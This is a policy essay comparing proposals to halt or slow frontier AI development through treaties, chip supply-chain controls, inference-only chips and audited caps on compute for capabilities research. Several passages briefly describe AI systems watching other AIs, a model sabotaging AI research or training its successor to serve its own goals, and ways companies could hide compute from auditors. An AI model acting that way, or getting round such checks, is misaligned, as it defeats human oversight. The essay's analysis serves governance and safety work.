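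This is well above the Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project's earlier worked example put most of the danger beyond that level. Plan A is meant to reduce the danger by slowing development and confining the AI. The models run in data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and other AIs watch everything they do. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that this would not contain a superintelligence, so the companies stop before building one.

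The US and China set the ceiling by looking at each other's research and negotiating. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main way the plan's rules get decided. Anyone can see roughly whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. If one government dislikes a foreign developer's work, the governments discuss it and may agree to ban it. Companies can study new algorithms but have to publish them, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains, and the Consortium (the countries in the agreement) decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

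Rodriguez and Cox say that each country, rather than a global regulator, would enforce these decisions on its own companies while the others verified the results. More countries would eventually join, but Alexander says they would not really have a vote, so the US and China would in practice decide when to raise the ceiling.

Openness lets governments respond to a dangerous new method that a limit on FLOP would miss. But it requires two rival states to keep agreeing on what is dangerous. Under the MIRI draft, a large run can't begin if either state objects. In Plan A, both states have to agree to raise the ceiling, but it seems they also have to agree to ban a particular line of research. A government that wanted a risky project to continue could therefore refuse to ban it.

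Plan A also slightly limits how fast the supply of chips can grow. The scenario caps growth in the production of computing power and robots at fourfold a year, according to *plan a by ai 2040*, a commentary that quotes it. The US cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, around 185 times the national stock that Berg and Ho estimated for a project at the end of 2027. The caps will probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, according to the commentary, because there is no obvious number for the two sides to settle on.

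With so much compute available, Plan A has to rely on inspectors to keep developers below the ceiling. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and thought that this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Inspectors would then have fewer chips to watch and a rule-breaker would have less compute to use, but customers and alignment researchers would have less too.

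Home computers would mostly stay outside the system. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that, under Plan A, governments would consider restrictions if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double. They might then require manufacturers to buy permits, or to redesign the chips so that nobody could use them to train AI.

### Why Plan A doesn't stay still

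In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues for continuing to raise the ceiling, mainly because the agreement probably won't last. The US and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty for decades, but the last of those treaties lost its force after the invasion of Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If governments spend fifty years doing very little and the agreement then collapses, the race restarts about where it left off. A covert project might also catch up eventually, and better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to train in secret. Alexander therefore thinks the plan should achieve its aims within a decade or two.

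Scher and colleagues are more worried about the AI that would do the alignment research. Either it would already have to be aligned, or people would have to get useful work out of it while it was misaligned. They find both unlikely, and think it would be hard to have justified confidence in either. They would prefer to prepare for a halt lasting decades, which world leaders could shorten if alignment turned out to be easier than expected.

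The choice between the two designs therefore depends on whether an agreement is likely to fail before top-human AI does something catastrophic. Plan A's proponents don't claim that it is safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that these proponents see a 5% to 20% chance of the plan, or something like it, happening, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Nobody can test these estimates in advance. But a 15% risk is high enough that a longer halt at a lower capability level would be better if it could last, and MIRI's researchers accept that it might not.

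### What companies could still compete over

The MIRI draft would end competition to build more capable general-purpose models. It limits training and bans research that would make these models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into more efficient AI chips. Companies could still compete by serving existing models at lower prices, building better products around them, or developing specialized AI for uses such as drug discovery. A frontier developer that had promised investors increasingly capable general-purpose models would have to change its business.

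Plan A leaves companies much more to compete over. They can train new models each time the ceiling rises, sell them to businesses and compete for scarce chips. But they have to publish their algorithms, so a company that makes a breakthrough will struggle to keep the benefit to itself. This removes some of the reward for racing, though a company could still profit by being first to turn a new method into a good product.

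Forethought worries that while the ceiling holds, companies will accumulate chips that could support much faster AI development, and everyone will be able to read about the methods that the Consortium has banned. A company or country that broke the agreement could use all of those methods almost immediately. Forethought thinks that one secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and that the number of companies and countries able to attempt this would grow during the 2030s.

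This problem is more serious for separate companies than for a single project, because more organizations might break the rules. If Forethought is right about the speed, an auditor who needs two weeks to confirm a violation would be too late. The MIRI draft reduces the danger by banning the research and by allowing the US and China to limit annual chip production. Plan A could in principle do the same, but would lose some of the economic growth that is meant to make the agreement attractive.

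### Why neither plan requires a merger

Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the existing proposals for avoiding a race. They reject every approach that would build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and a merger wouldn't provide that knowledge. Once a treaty forbids the dangerous training runs, it matters little whether developers are public or private. The draft therefore lets large data centres stay in place under private ownership. People with smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. A global project under international monitoring appears only at the end, as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

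Plan A's main purpose is to stop the race between the US and China, which would continue even if the American companies merged. Its auditors would check the work in a data centre no matter who owned it. Keeping several developers also helps the plan, because AIs from other companies and countries help monitor each developer's models. If every model came from one project, the monitoring AIs would be more likely to share the faults of the AI they monitored.

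A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that none of the group's scenarios has the US government take over the AI companies, although the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations might give it the legal means. The reader objects that a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would be very unlikely to leave it in private hands.

This suggests that a government might not choose licensing even if it would work, but it doesn't show that licensing would fail to enforce a hold. Politicians alarmed enough to inspect every large data centre might also be willing to nationalize the companies, especially if voters already distrusted the companies. Nationalization would be less likely if the chip register and the inspectors were in place before politicians became alarmed.

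## Controls built into chips and their supply

Inspectors can miss an unlicensed training run, or find it too late to stop it. Some researchers would therefore build limits into the chips themselves, so that training a frontier model on them would be impractical for anyone, whether they had bought, rented or stolen them. Governments would use the supply chain to decide which kinds of chip reach the market, and would require each chip to have features that report or restrict its use.

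Governments could start using the supply chain this way now. Most of the chip features would take years to develop, and the millions of chips already in data centres don't have them.

### Where governments can cut off supply

The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print AI chips, and it relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling one would be very hard.

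ASML sells its machines to foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculations. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins the logic to high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. With so few factories involved, governments could halt production of AI chips. The paper also argues that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

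*Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Restricting packaging or high-bandwidth memory would therefore mostly affect AI, while closing advanced logic lines would mostly affect products other than AI chips.

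All four designers are American, so Congress could require a new feature in most of the world's AI chips by regulating a few firms. To halt production, the US would need help from other governments, particularly those of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China has come closest to building its own supply chain. But in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says China can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components.

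The last place to refuse supply is the data centre, where cloud companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts. Suspension is the fastest control, but it doesn't affect a developer that owns its chips, and a customer can move to a provider in another country. Controls further up the chain take longer to work. A ban on new lithography machines, for example, would leave existing factories producing chips for years.

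None of this does much about chips already sold. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that US export controls cover sales but don't verify where the chips end up, and smugglers take advantage of this.

### Features that report or restrict a chip's use

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports on its use or limits it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 controls on AI hardware, including administrative ones such as export rules, and rates how ready each one is. A "near-term" control needs engineering but no fundamental research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to a prototype. The ratings are as of April 2026 and are based on published documents, not tests of devices.

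Location reporting is probably the control closest to being used. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because light can't make a longer round trip in that time. A dishonest owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

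The check relies on a secret key that stays inside the chip. An owner who copied the key could use a device in a permitted country to answer the check for a chip somewhere else. The check also doesn't show what a chip is doing, so a company could break a hold from a data centre in a permitted location.

A renewable licence lets the regulator act on such reports. The chip works only while it has a valid code from the regulator, and each code expires. In Ansari's most detailed design, thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, and each controls some circuitry that the chip needs. Without a new code, the blocks introduce faults until the chip is useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The research organization RAND describes a gentler version that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of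 its normal performance.

Licences fail if the owner can defeat the lock, and the owner may have the chip in a private building for years. If the lock consists of many blocks scattered across the chip, an attacker would have to disable a great many of them, but they are exposed on its surface. Designers could instead put one guard processor in a sealed enclosure that destroys its secrets when opened. This is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats it. Even a perfect lock is a blunt way to enforce a hold on training, since refusing to renew a chip's licence also stops it from serving customers. The power to switch off other people's chips could also be abused.

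Limits on linking chips would separate the two uses better. During training, every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*. One proposal would keep traffic between chips below 1 gigabyte a second outside a pre-approved group. At two bytes per parameter, an update to a trillion-parameter model is about 2 terabytes, which would take over half an hour to send through one link at that speed. A large training run needs many thousands of updates. Splitting each update across many links would help, but training would still be much slower than on an ordinary cluster.

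A limit on communication speed is less effective against newer training methods, which need much less communication. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly. Nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training without restricting other large scientific computing.

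Metering counts the operations a chip performs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps that would stop a run once it passed a FLOP limit. Such a cap can't work on each chip alone. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit, on 1,000 chips. Each chip performs only 10^21 FLOP, about a month's work, so a cap low enough to prevent the run would also stop an ordinary customer's chip after a month. The meters would have to feed a system that tracks which chips worked on the same model.

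Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations and data traffic. Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari thinks the counters might be adequate for cooperative domestic companies but are the weakest option against anyone trying to cheat.

### Chips that run models but can't practically train them

Training changes a model's weights and inference doesn't, so a designer can make an inference-only chip by restricting the operations that training needs and specializing the chip for those that inference needs. The designer could also limit the chip to approved models. The most extreme version builds one model's weights into the circuitry, so that the chip can't run anything else.

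Chips built to run a single model already exist, but they aren't very attractive when a better model appears every few months, according to the English version of the article by Eichengreen and his colleagues in Mint. A hold on new models would give each chip a longer useful life. But a regulator would have to choose which models to approve before the factory made the chips, and a fault in the weights would be very hard to correct afterwards.

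How well inference-only chips limit training depends on how restricted they are. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from its scores. Making the attempts is inference, and it takes much of the computing. If inference-only chips could load any weights, a developer might use many of them for the attempts and a smaller number of older chips to update the model. Chips with weights fixed in the circuitry would prevent this, because the developer couldn't load the updated model onto them.

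Designers may be able to adapt general chips too. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system. Reducing one kind of fast memory to an eighth of its size made the chip about 80% slower at reading a prompt but barely affected its speed at writing the answer. Training is more like reading a prompt, since both process a lot of text at once, so a similar restriction might slow training more than inference. This is speculative, because the experiments covered only simulated inference.

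The table shows how far each control had got.

| Control | What existed in 2026 | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Secure hardware on the H100 that could support it | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant version requires R&D |
| Renewable licences | Secure start-up and identity checks on the H100; detailed designs for the lock | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking | Fast links between chips, but no enforced restriction | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on outside networks |
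| Metering | Counters on the H100 that an owner could tamper with | Requires R&D |
| Inference-only chips | Some chips for a single model | Not rated |

Ansari also assesses a system in which several governments would each have to sign electronically before a training run could start. The system is speculative and has no prototype. The MIRI draft gives American and Chinese inspectors the same veto on paper instead of electronically, so they could use it much sooner.

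### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, a team of 26 researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that combines control of the supply chain with a new kind of chip. They call it a "hardwired" pause. It has four parts:

- Governments halt production of training-capable chips, including the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia sells.
- Manufacturers switch to inference-only chips for approved models.
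- Governments register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody uses them for training.
- Owners give up those chips as the inference-only ones become available.

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the plan, told Nautilus that the pause might last "maybe 10 years". Eichengreen and colleagues say a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training methods become more efficient. Those efficiency gains would make cheating easier each year even if nobody made another chip capable of training AI.

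The 10-year figure also assumes that both the US and China take part. Each government would pause only if it could verify that the other had done so. Holliday thinks the US could pause alone for a while, which might encourage China to join.

The main reason given for optimism is the size of a frontier training run. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Training a model well beyond it would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and their owner would have to persuade everyone that the chips were being used for something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

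There are also records of existing chips from when companies buy them or claim them as business expenses. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of these chips. The remaining 0.1% could still matter, since it would be 27,000 of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho expected in the US at the end of 2027. If one group obtained all 27,000, it could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is less than a quarter of the largest run known in July 2025, but around 90 times the MIRI limit. The hardwired pause is therefore a more convincing way to stop advances beyond today's frontier than to enforce a much lower ceiling.

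The hardwired pause does address one of the main dangers of Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing while both sides comply with a pause, a secret effort can reach the frozen frontier sooner. With hardwired limits, companies could keep adding chips for customers without adding to the stock that could restart the race. Forethought's worry about stockpiled chips would be much less serious, but its worry about stockpiled banned methods would remain.

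The plan would also make a hold slow to lift. Once the old chips were gone, governments that wanted to resume frontier training would have to wait for factories to produce new ones. The delay would make a sudden breakout harder, but it would be a drawback if researchers solved alignment early.

Mint also warns that policymakers may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that the plan needs a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. Developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists, because nobody could train a competing model.

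The plan also shares a weakness of the MIRI draft. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that limits on training become less relevant once someone has trained a dangerous system. An Automated Coder running on inference-only chips couldn't train its successor on them, but it could write the code and work on better training methods for a covert project. Like the MIRI draft, *The Closing Window* (2026) would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

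### The chips already installed

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering and similar features, and that these would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If development began in January 2027, the features would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That is later than any of the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder, so the features would probably arrive too late to start a hold at that level, though they could help maintain one.

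Chips with a new feature can come to provide most computing power within a few years. If total computing power doubles every year and every chip sold from January 2029 has the feature, those chips would provide half of all computing power by January 2030 and seven eighths by January 2032.

The share is a poor guide to security, though, because the old chips would still work. If owners scrapped a quarter of their remaining old chips each year, a stock of 27 million H100-equivalents would take about 16 years to fall below the 290,000 needed for a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days. To enforce a hold, governments would have to take the old chips out of service early or keep monitoring them.

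Replacing existing chips early would be expensive. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, a stock of 27 million would have cost more than $800 billion when new, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less. Owners would presumably want compensation. Replacements would also take up factory capacity that could otherwise make additional chips. In May, CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wrote that chip manufacturing was becoming a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. Chips with a model's weights in their circuitry might need less high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, and so be easier to supply.

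Until the replacements arrive, somebody has to check that the old chips do only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three technical methods and says at least one would have to work very well:

- The operator proves what more than 95% of the computation or memory was doing, which leaves little room for hidden training.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a partly trained model can't build up there.
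- Inspectors recompute the chips' outputs closely enough that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards, so a hold that depended on automatic checks of existing chips would not be ready to start either.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for hardware controls, because people can verify compliance. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier companies and could read their messages, code and computing records. This makes a pause within a year or two more plausible, but it gives up much of the appeal of hardware controls, which were supposed to work without anyone monitoring researchers.

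A government that wanted a hold by 2028 would therefore have to begin with human inspectors and a register of chips. It could halt production of training-capable chips at the same time, which would keep the number of chips to track from growing. Customers might then face a shortage until factories could make enough inference-only chips. Starting work on those chips before anyone agreed to a hold would make the shortage shorter.

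### Compared with a single project

With hardware limits, OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors could keep their owners, staff and products. The same limits would apply to a startup, a foreign buyer or a thief, while a merger binds only the organizations in it. An inference-only chip could also be less intrusive than an inspector or a government owner, since it doesn't need to report anything about its user.

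Inference-only chips, which run models but can't train them, prevent some safety research. To test whether a monitoring method can catch a deceptive model, for example, a researcher might deliberately train a model to deceive. That experiment can use the same chips and operations as training that makes a model more capable, so an inference-only chip prevents both. The director of a single project could approve the safety experiment and still forbid the capability training.

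Mint suggests that governments could set up internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Whoever decides which experiments to allow could make mistakes, but a small preserve would limit the damage. A preserve with 10,000 chips like those that trained Astra could run many modest experiments, but would need at least three years to repeat the Astra run by the same methods.

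## Auditing how each company divides its compute

An auditor who can read a company's code and records can allow a safety experiment while forbidding work on a better model, which an inference-only chip cannot do. Some proposals therefore leave the companies' chips unchanged and limit how much of their compute may go to capabilities R&D, meaning research, experiments and training that make AI models more capable. Companies could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research.

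For a government that wants to slow American developers soon, this is probably the closest substitute for a merger, because nobody would have to design new hardware or reach an agreement with China first. But a cap would depend on an accurate account of what each company does with its chips.

Larsen and Dean proposed verified compute allocation disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). Under this plan, each company regularly reports how it divided its compute among uses, and an independent auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean, who work with the AI Futures Project, published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

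### From computer logs to a published figure

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say each entry should give the type of chip, the hours of chip time and who ran the job. One sample entry is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which could mean 1,000 chips running for four days.

The entry for a research job also points to its code and data, the AI agent that started it, and any further jobs that the job started. An auditor could then trace a chain of automated experiments back to its source. If the job runs a model, the entry names the model and shows whether its output will be used in training. The entry also includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep one for that customer.

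Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. This can change the result a lot. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s and 250,000 newer chips that are each twice as fast, and it uses only the newer ones for capabilities R&D. A chip count puts the R&D share at a third, while H100-equivalents put it at half. People can also disagree about the right ratio, since a new chip might be three times as fast at training but only twice as fast at inference. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such technical ambiguities could create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds.

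The company then classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities R&D includes training more capable models, running experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and any internal inference that supports this work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because chips were spare, out of service or newly installed.

The proposal includes an example disclosure, first without a cap and then after a company has moved compute away from capabilities R&D.

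| Use of compute | Without a cap | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities allocation, which falls from 66% to 20%. Some of the compute used to serve customers counts toward this allocation because a company can use its models' answers to train the next model.

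The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities R&D, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute it classified this way was really going to capabilities R&D, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, although someone would still have to recognize it.

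Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that frontier developers publish under SB 53, a California law. As soon as possible, they would move it somewhere misreporting carries real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. Anthropic could do this already, since it listed its shares in November, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves to avoid lying to investors.

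*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two checks for an auditor. The first confirms that the company's visible compute is divided as reported, and the second confirms that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on its visible chips and break it on hidden ones. This includes many rules that require safety precautions, since a company could switch off the precautions on its hidden chips.

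The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify today or in the near future. Dean and Larsen are more cautious and think their basic method would not be robust enough once a cap gave companies a strong reason to cheat. A company might leave jobs out of the log, use someone else's chips, or mislabel capabilities R&D as other work. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside chips and false labels, since managers could drift into either without telling an outright lie. They want each company to state explicitly that it is doing neither.

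Companies could publish audited figures on how they divide their compute before any law requires it. At present, when a company says it is slowing down, its rivals mostly have to take its word for it. Audited figures would let them check. A rival might still choose to exploit another company's restraint, so disclosure would make a joint slowdown easier but wouldn't give any company a reason to go first.

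### What a 15% cap would do

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the capabilities allocation, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress keeps accelerating.

Two calculations suggest that the estimate is about the right size. If a company cut the share of its compute used for capabilities R&D from the example's 66% to 15%, it would have 4.4 times less compute for that work. If training runs would otherwise grow about fourfold a year, the rate that Epoch considered in its earlier work, the cut would set the company back by roughly 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. At that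 rate, a 4.4-fold cut would set the company back by around 7 months. Neither calculation allows for AI speeding up its own development, so they only check the order of magnitude.

The January start date is a more obvious problem. As of early December 2026, it is only weeks away and no law requires a cap. Companies could adopt one voluntarily by then, but legislation would take longer and probably gain less time.

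Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

A cap on capabilities R&D addresses a gap in rules that only delay training. If companies can't start a large run but can keep experimenting, they accumulate better methods that they haven't used yet, which Lifland calls a software overhang. When the companies get permission to train, they can apply all the improvements at once, and in the meantime China could steal them. A cap on capabilities R&D restricts the experiments too, so fewer unused improvements build up.

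But a percentage cap allows more compute every time a company buys chips. For a company with one million H100-equivalents, the cap would cut the capabilities allocation from 660,000 to 150,000. If the company doubled its stock of chips every year, the allocation would return to 660,000 in a little over two years. Even the initial 150,000 could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a little over six months at 40% utilization. Companies would still have a reason to buy more chips than their rivals, because each purchase would raise their allowance.

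One remedy is to limit the amount of compute rather than the share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 proposal by the blogger felipecalerof, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies put into internal R&D, along with further restrictions. If the government set that cap as a fixed number of H100-equivalents, buying more chips wouldn't raise it.

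Either kind of cap has to cover every company large enough to matter. A developer with 200,000 chips and no cap could put more compute into capabilities R&D than one with a million chips and a 15% cap.

Companies would also need a profitable use for the chips they took away from research, because they often can't stop paying for them. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on infrastructure, about 80% of which it can't cancel or must pay regardless of use. Serving more customers would help cover this expense. Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that demand for advanced AI will probably exceed the supply of compute, but that forecast is for investors and presumably assumes that the models keep improving. In the example disclosure, the share of compute that serves customers rises from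 21% to 52%, and a company might have to cut its prices a lot to sell that much.

If the cap ended, the company could return those chips to capabilities R&D almost immediately. Forethought worries about the same thing happening on a larger scale under Plan A. The AI Futures Project considers this risk less important for a domestic slowdown, which would probably last only about a year and leave less time for spare compute to build up.

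If only the US capped compute, it would also lose some of its lead over China, though ChinaTalk expects it would probably keep part of it. Each step up in ability requires several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than that share suggests. Chinese developers would also have fewer American advances to copy.

### How much error a cap can tolerate

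Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to deceive the auditor. In their summary of this claim, they don't specify what the 6% is a share of. The disclosure lists every use as a share of the company's total compute, so the natural reading is that 6% of the total could be in the wrong category, but the figure could also mean 6% of the capabilities allocation.

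The difference is large for the company with one million H100-equivalents. If the error is 6% of all its compute, the company could use 60,000 chips for capabilities R&D without the auditor knowing. It might report 15% while using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. By the same fourfold-growth calculation, the cap would then set it back by about 10 months instead of 13. If the error is 6% of the capabilities allocation, only 9,000 chips would be missing from the report, and the true share would be 15.9%.

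On either reading, a cap meant to slow development would still be mostly effective, but a rule meant to stop it has less room for error. In 100 days, 60,000 hidden chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly half the compute of the largest training run known in July 2025 and 200 times the limit in the MIRI draft. That probably wouldn't be enough to produce a model far beyond today's best, but it would be enough to run many experiments or give an existing model a lot of extra training.

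The 6% is also the authors' projection for a system they hope others will help make workable. The estimate would be more convincing after a trial in which one team tried to hide capabilities R&D inside a real company and another tried to find it.

### Rules that slow development and rules that stop it

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had suggested four other rules for American companies. The table compares them with the 15% cap, again for a company with one million H100-equivalents.

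| Rule | Compute left for capabilities R&D | Can it hold capability? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap | 150,000 H100-equivalents | No, it slows progress |
| All compute goes to serving customers | None | Yes, apart from small gains |
| 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | 50,000, plus whatever the safety research contributes | No, it slows progress |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | No limit | No, but it slows fast progress the most |
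| At most about 1% existential risk a month | Depends on the assessors | Yes, if they judge further training too dangerous |

If AI companies had to use all their compute to serve customers and leave any unsold capacity idle, they would have none left for training. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this rule with essentially no preparation. Researchers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data to use after the rule ended. A bigger drawback is that companies couldn't run safety experiments on their own chips, which would defeat much of the purpose of a hold on training.

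The second rule restores some of that research. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. They could also donate the 25% to safety nonprofits instead. At most 5% would remain for capabilities R&D. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let them use the 70% to improve their own models.

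The AI Futures Project points out that most of the extra time gained from any constant percentage comes at fairly low levels of AI ability, where the group thinks a delay is worth least. Its own modelling partly addresses this weakness by assuming that the 70% and 25% minimums start only when companies reach the Automated Coder milestone.

An age limit on the models used for research would be better timed. The group's best guess is that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. While AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so the rule would hinder research little. If automated research began to produce a year's worth of progress every month, a nine-month delay would be a very large handicap. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, because they would expect it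 to have little effect. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own goals.

An age limit still wouldn't cap the ability of models used for AI research. People could keep training better models with the help of older ones, and each new model would become available for research nine months later. A stricter version would permanently bar models above a fixed level of ability from AI research. The group thinks the US could do this alone only if that level were fairly high.

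Amodei recommends a waiting period, a similar but shorter rule that regulators could extend. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think his proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. If "stop" means hold capability at a fixed level, an age limit of any length also fails.

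Lifland argues that checking a model's age requires much the same audit as checking compute. The auditor has to confirm that no internal job is running a model that is too new, and that the company isn't getting its research done through the service it sells to customers or through a rival's. Both checks depend on having accounted for all the company's chips.

The fourth rule directly limits existential risk, meaning the chance that a company's work leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Several outside groups with employee-level access would estimate this risk for each company's work over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each group the same weight for every company. The AI Futures Project's example allows an average of roughly 1% a month per company. If three companies were at that level, the total risk would reach 40% after about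 17 months, the same total as in the project's earlier example. The project admits that this is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit would give companies more ways to comply. If a company caught a model trying to train its successor to serve the model's own goals, it could withdraw that model and keep working with a safer one. Companies might also agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but easier to control, since this would lower each company's risk estimate. If the assessors concluded that nobody could safely train a model beyond the current level, the limit would amount to a hold.

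Those conclusions would rest on estimates that nobody can test and that a hostile government could abuse, and the companies would pressure the people making the estimates. The AI Futures Project cites METR's published risk report as an existing example of outside assessment, but notes that it contains no numerical estimates. For now, relying on such conclusions is a poor way to enforce a hold, though it might eventually be a good way to decide when to lift one.

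### Safety research that also improves capability

Only the second rule sets aside compute for safety research, and someone has to decide what qualifies. Suppose a safety team builds a tool that finds the step at which a model's reasoning goes wrong. The tool could help auditors catch a model that is deceiving them. The company could also use it to correct the model during training, which would make the model better at mathematics and programming. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities in this way. It thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about the work.

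For the 15% cap, Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities R&D if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. They admit there are many edge cases, but think the exact definition isn't that important as long as companies can't use the remaining compute for work that greatly improves their models.

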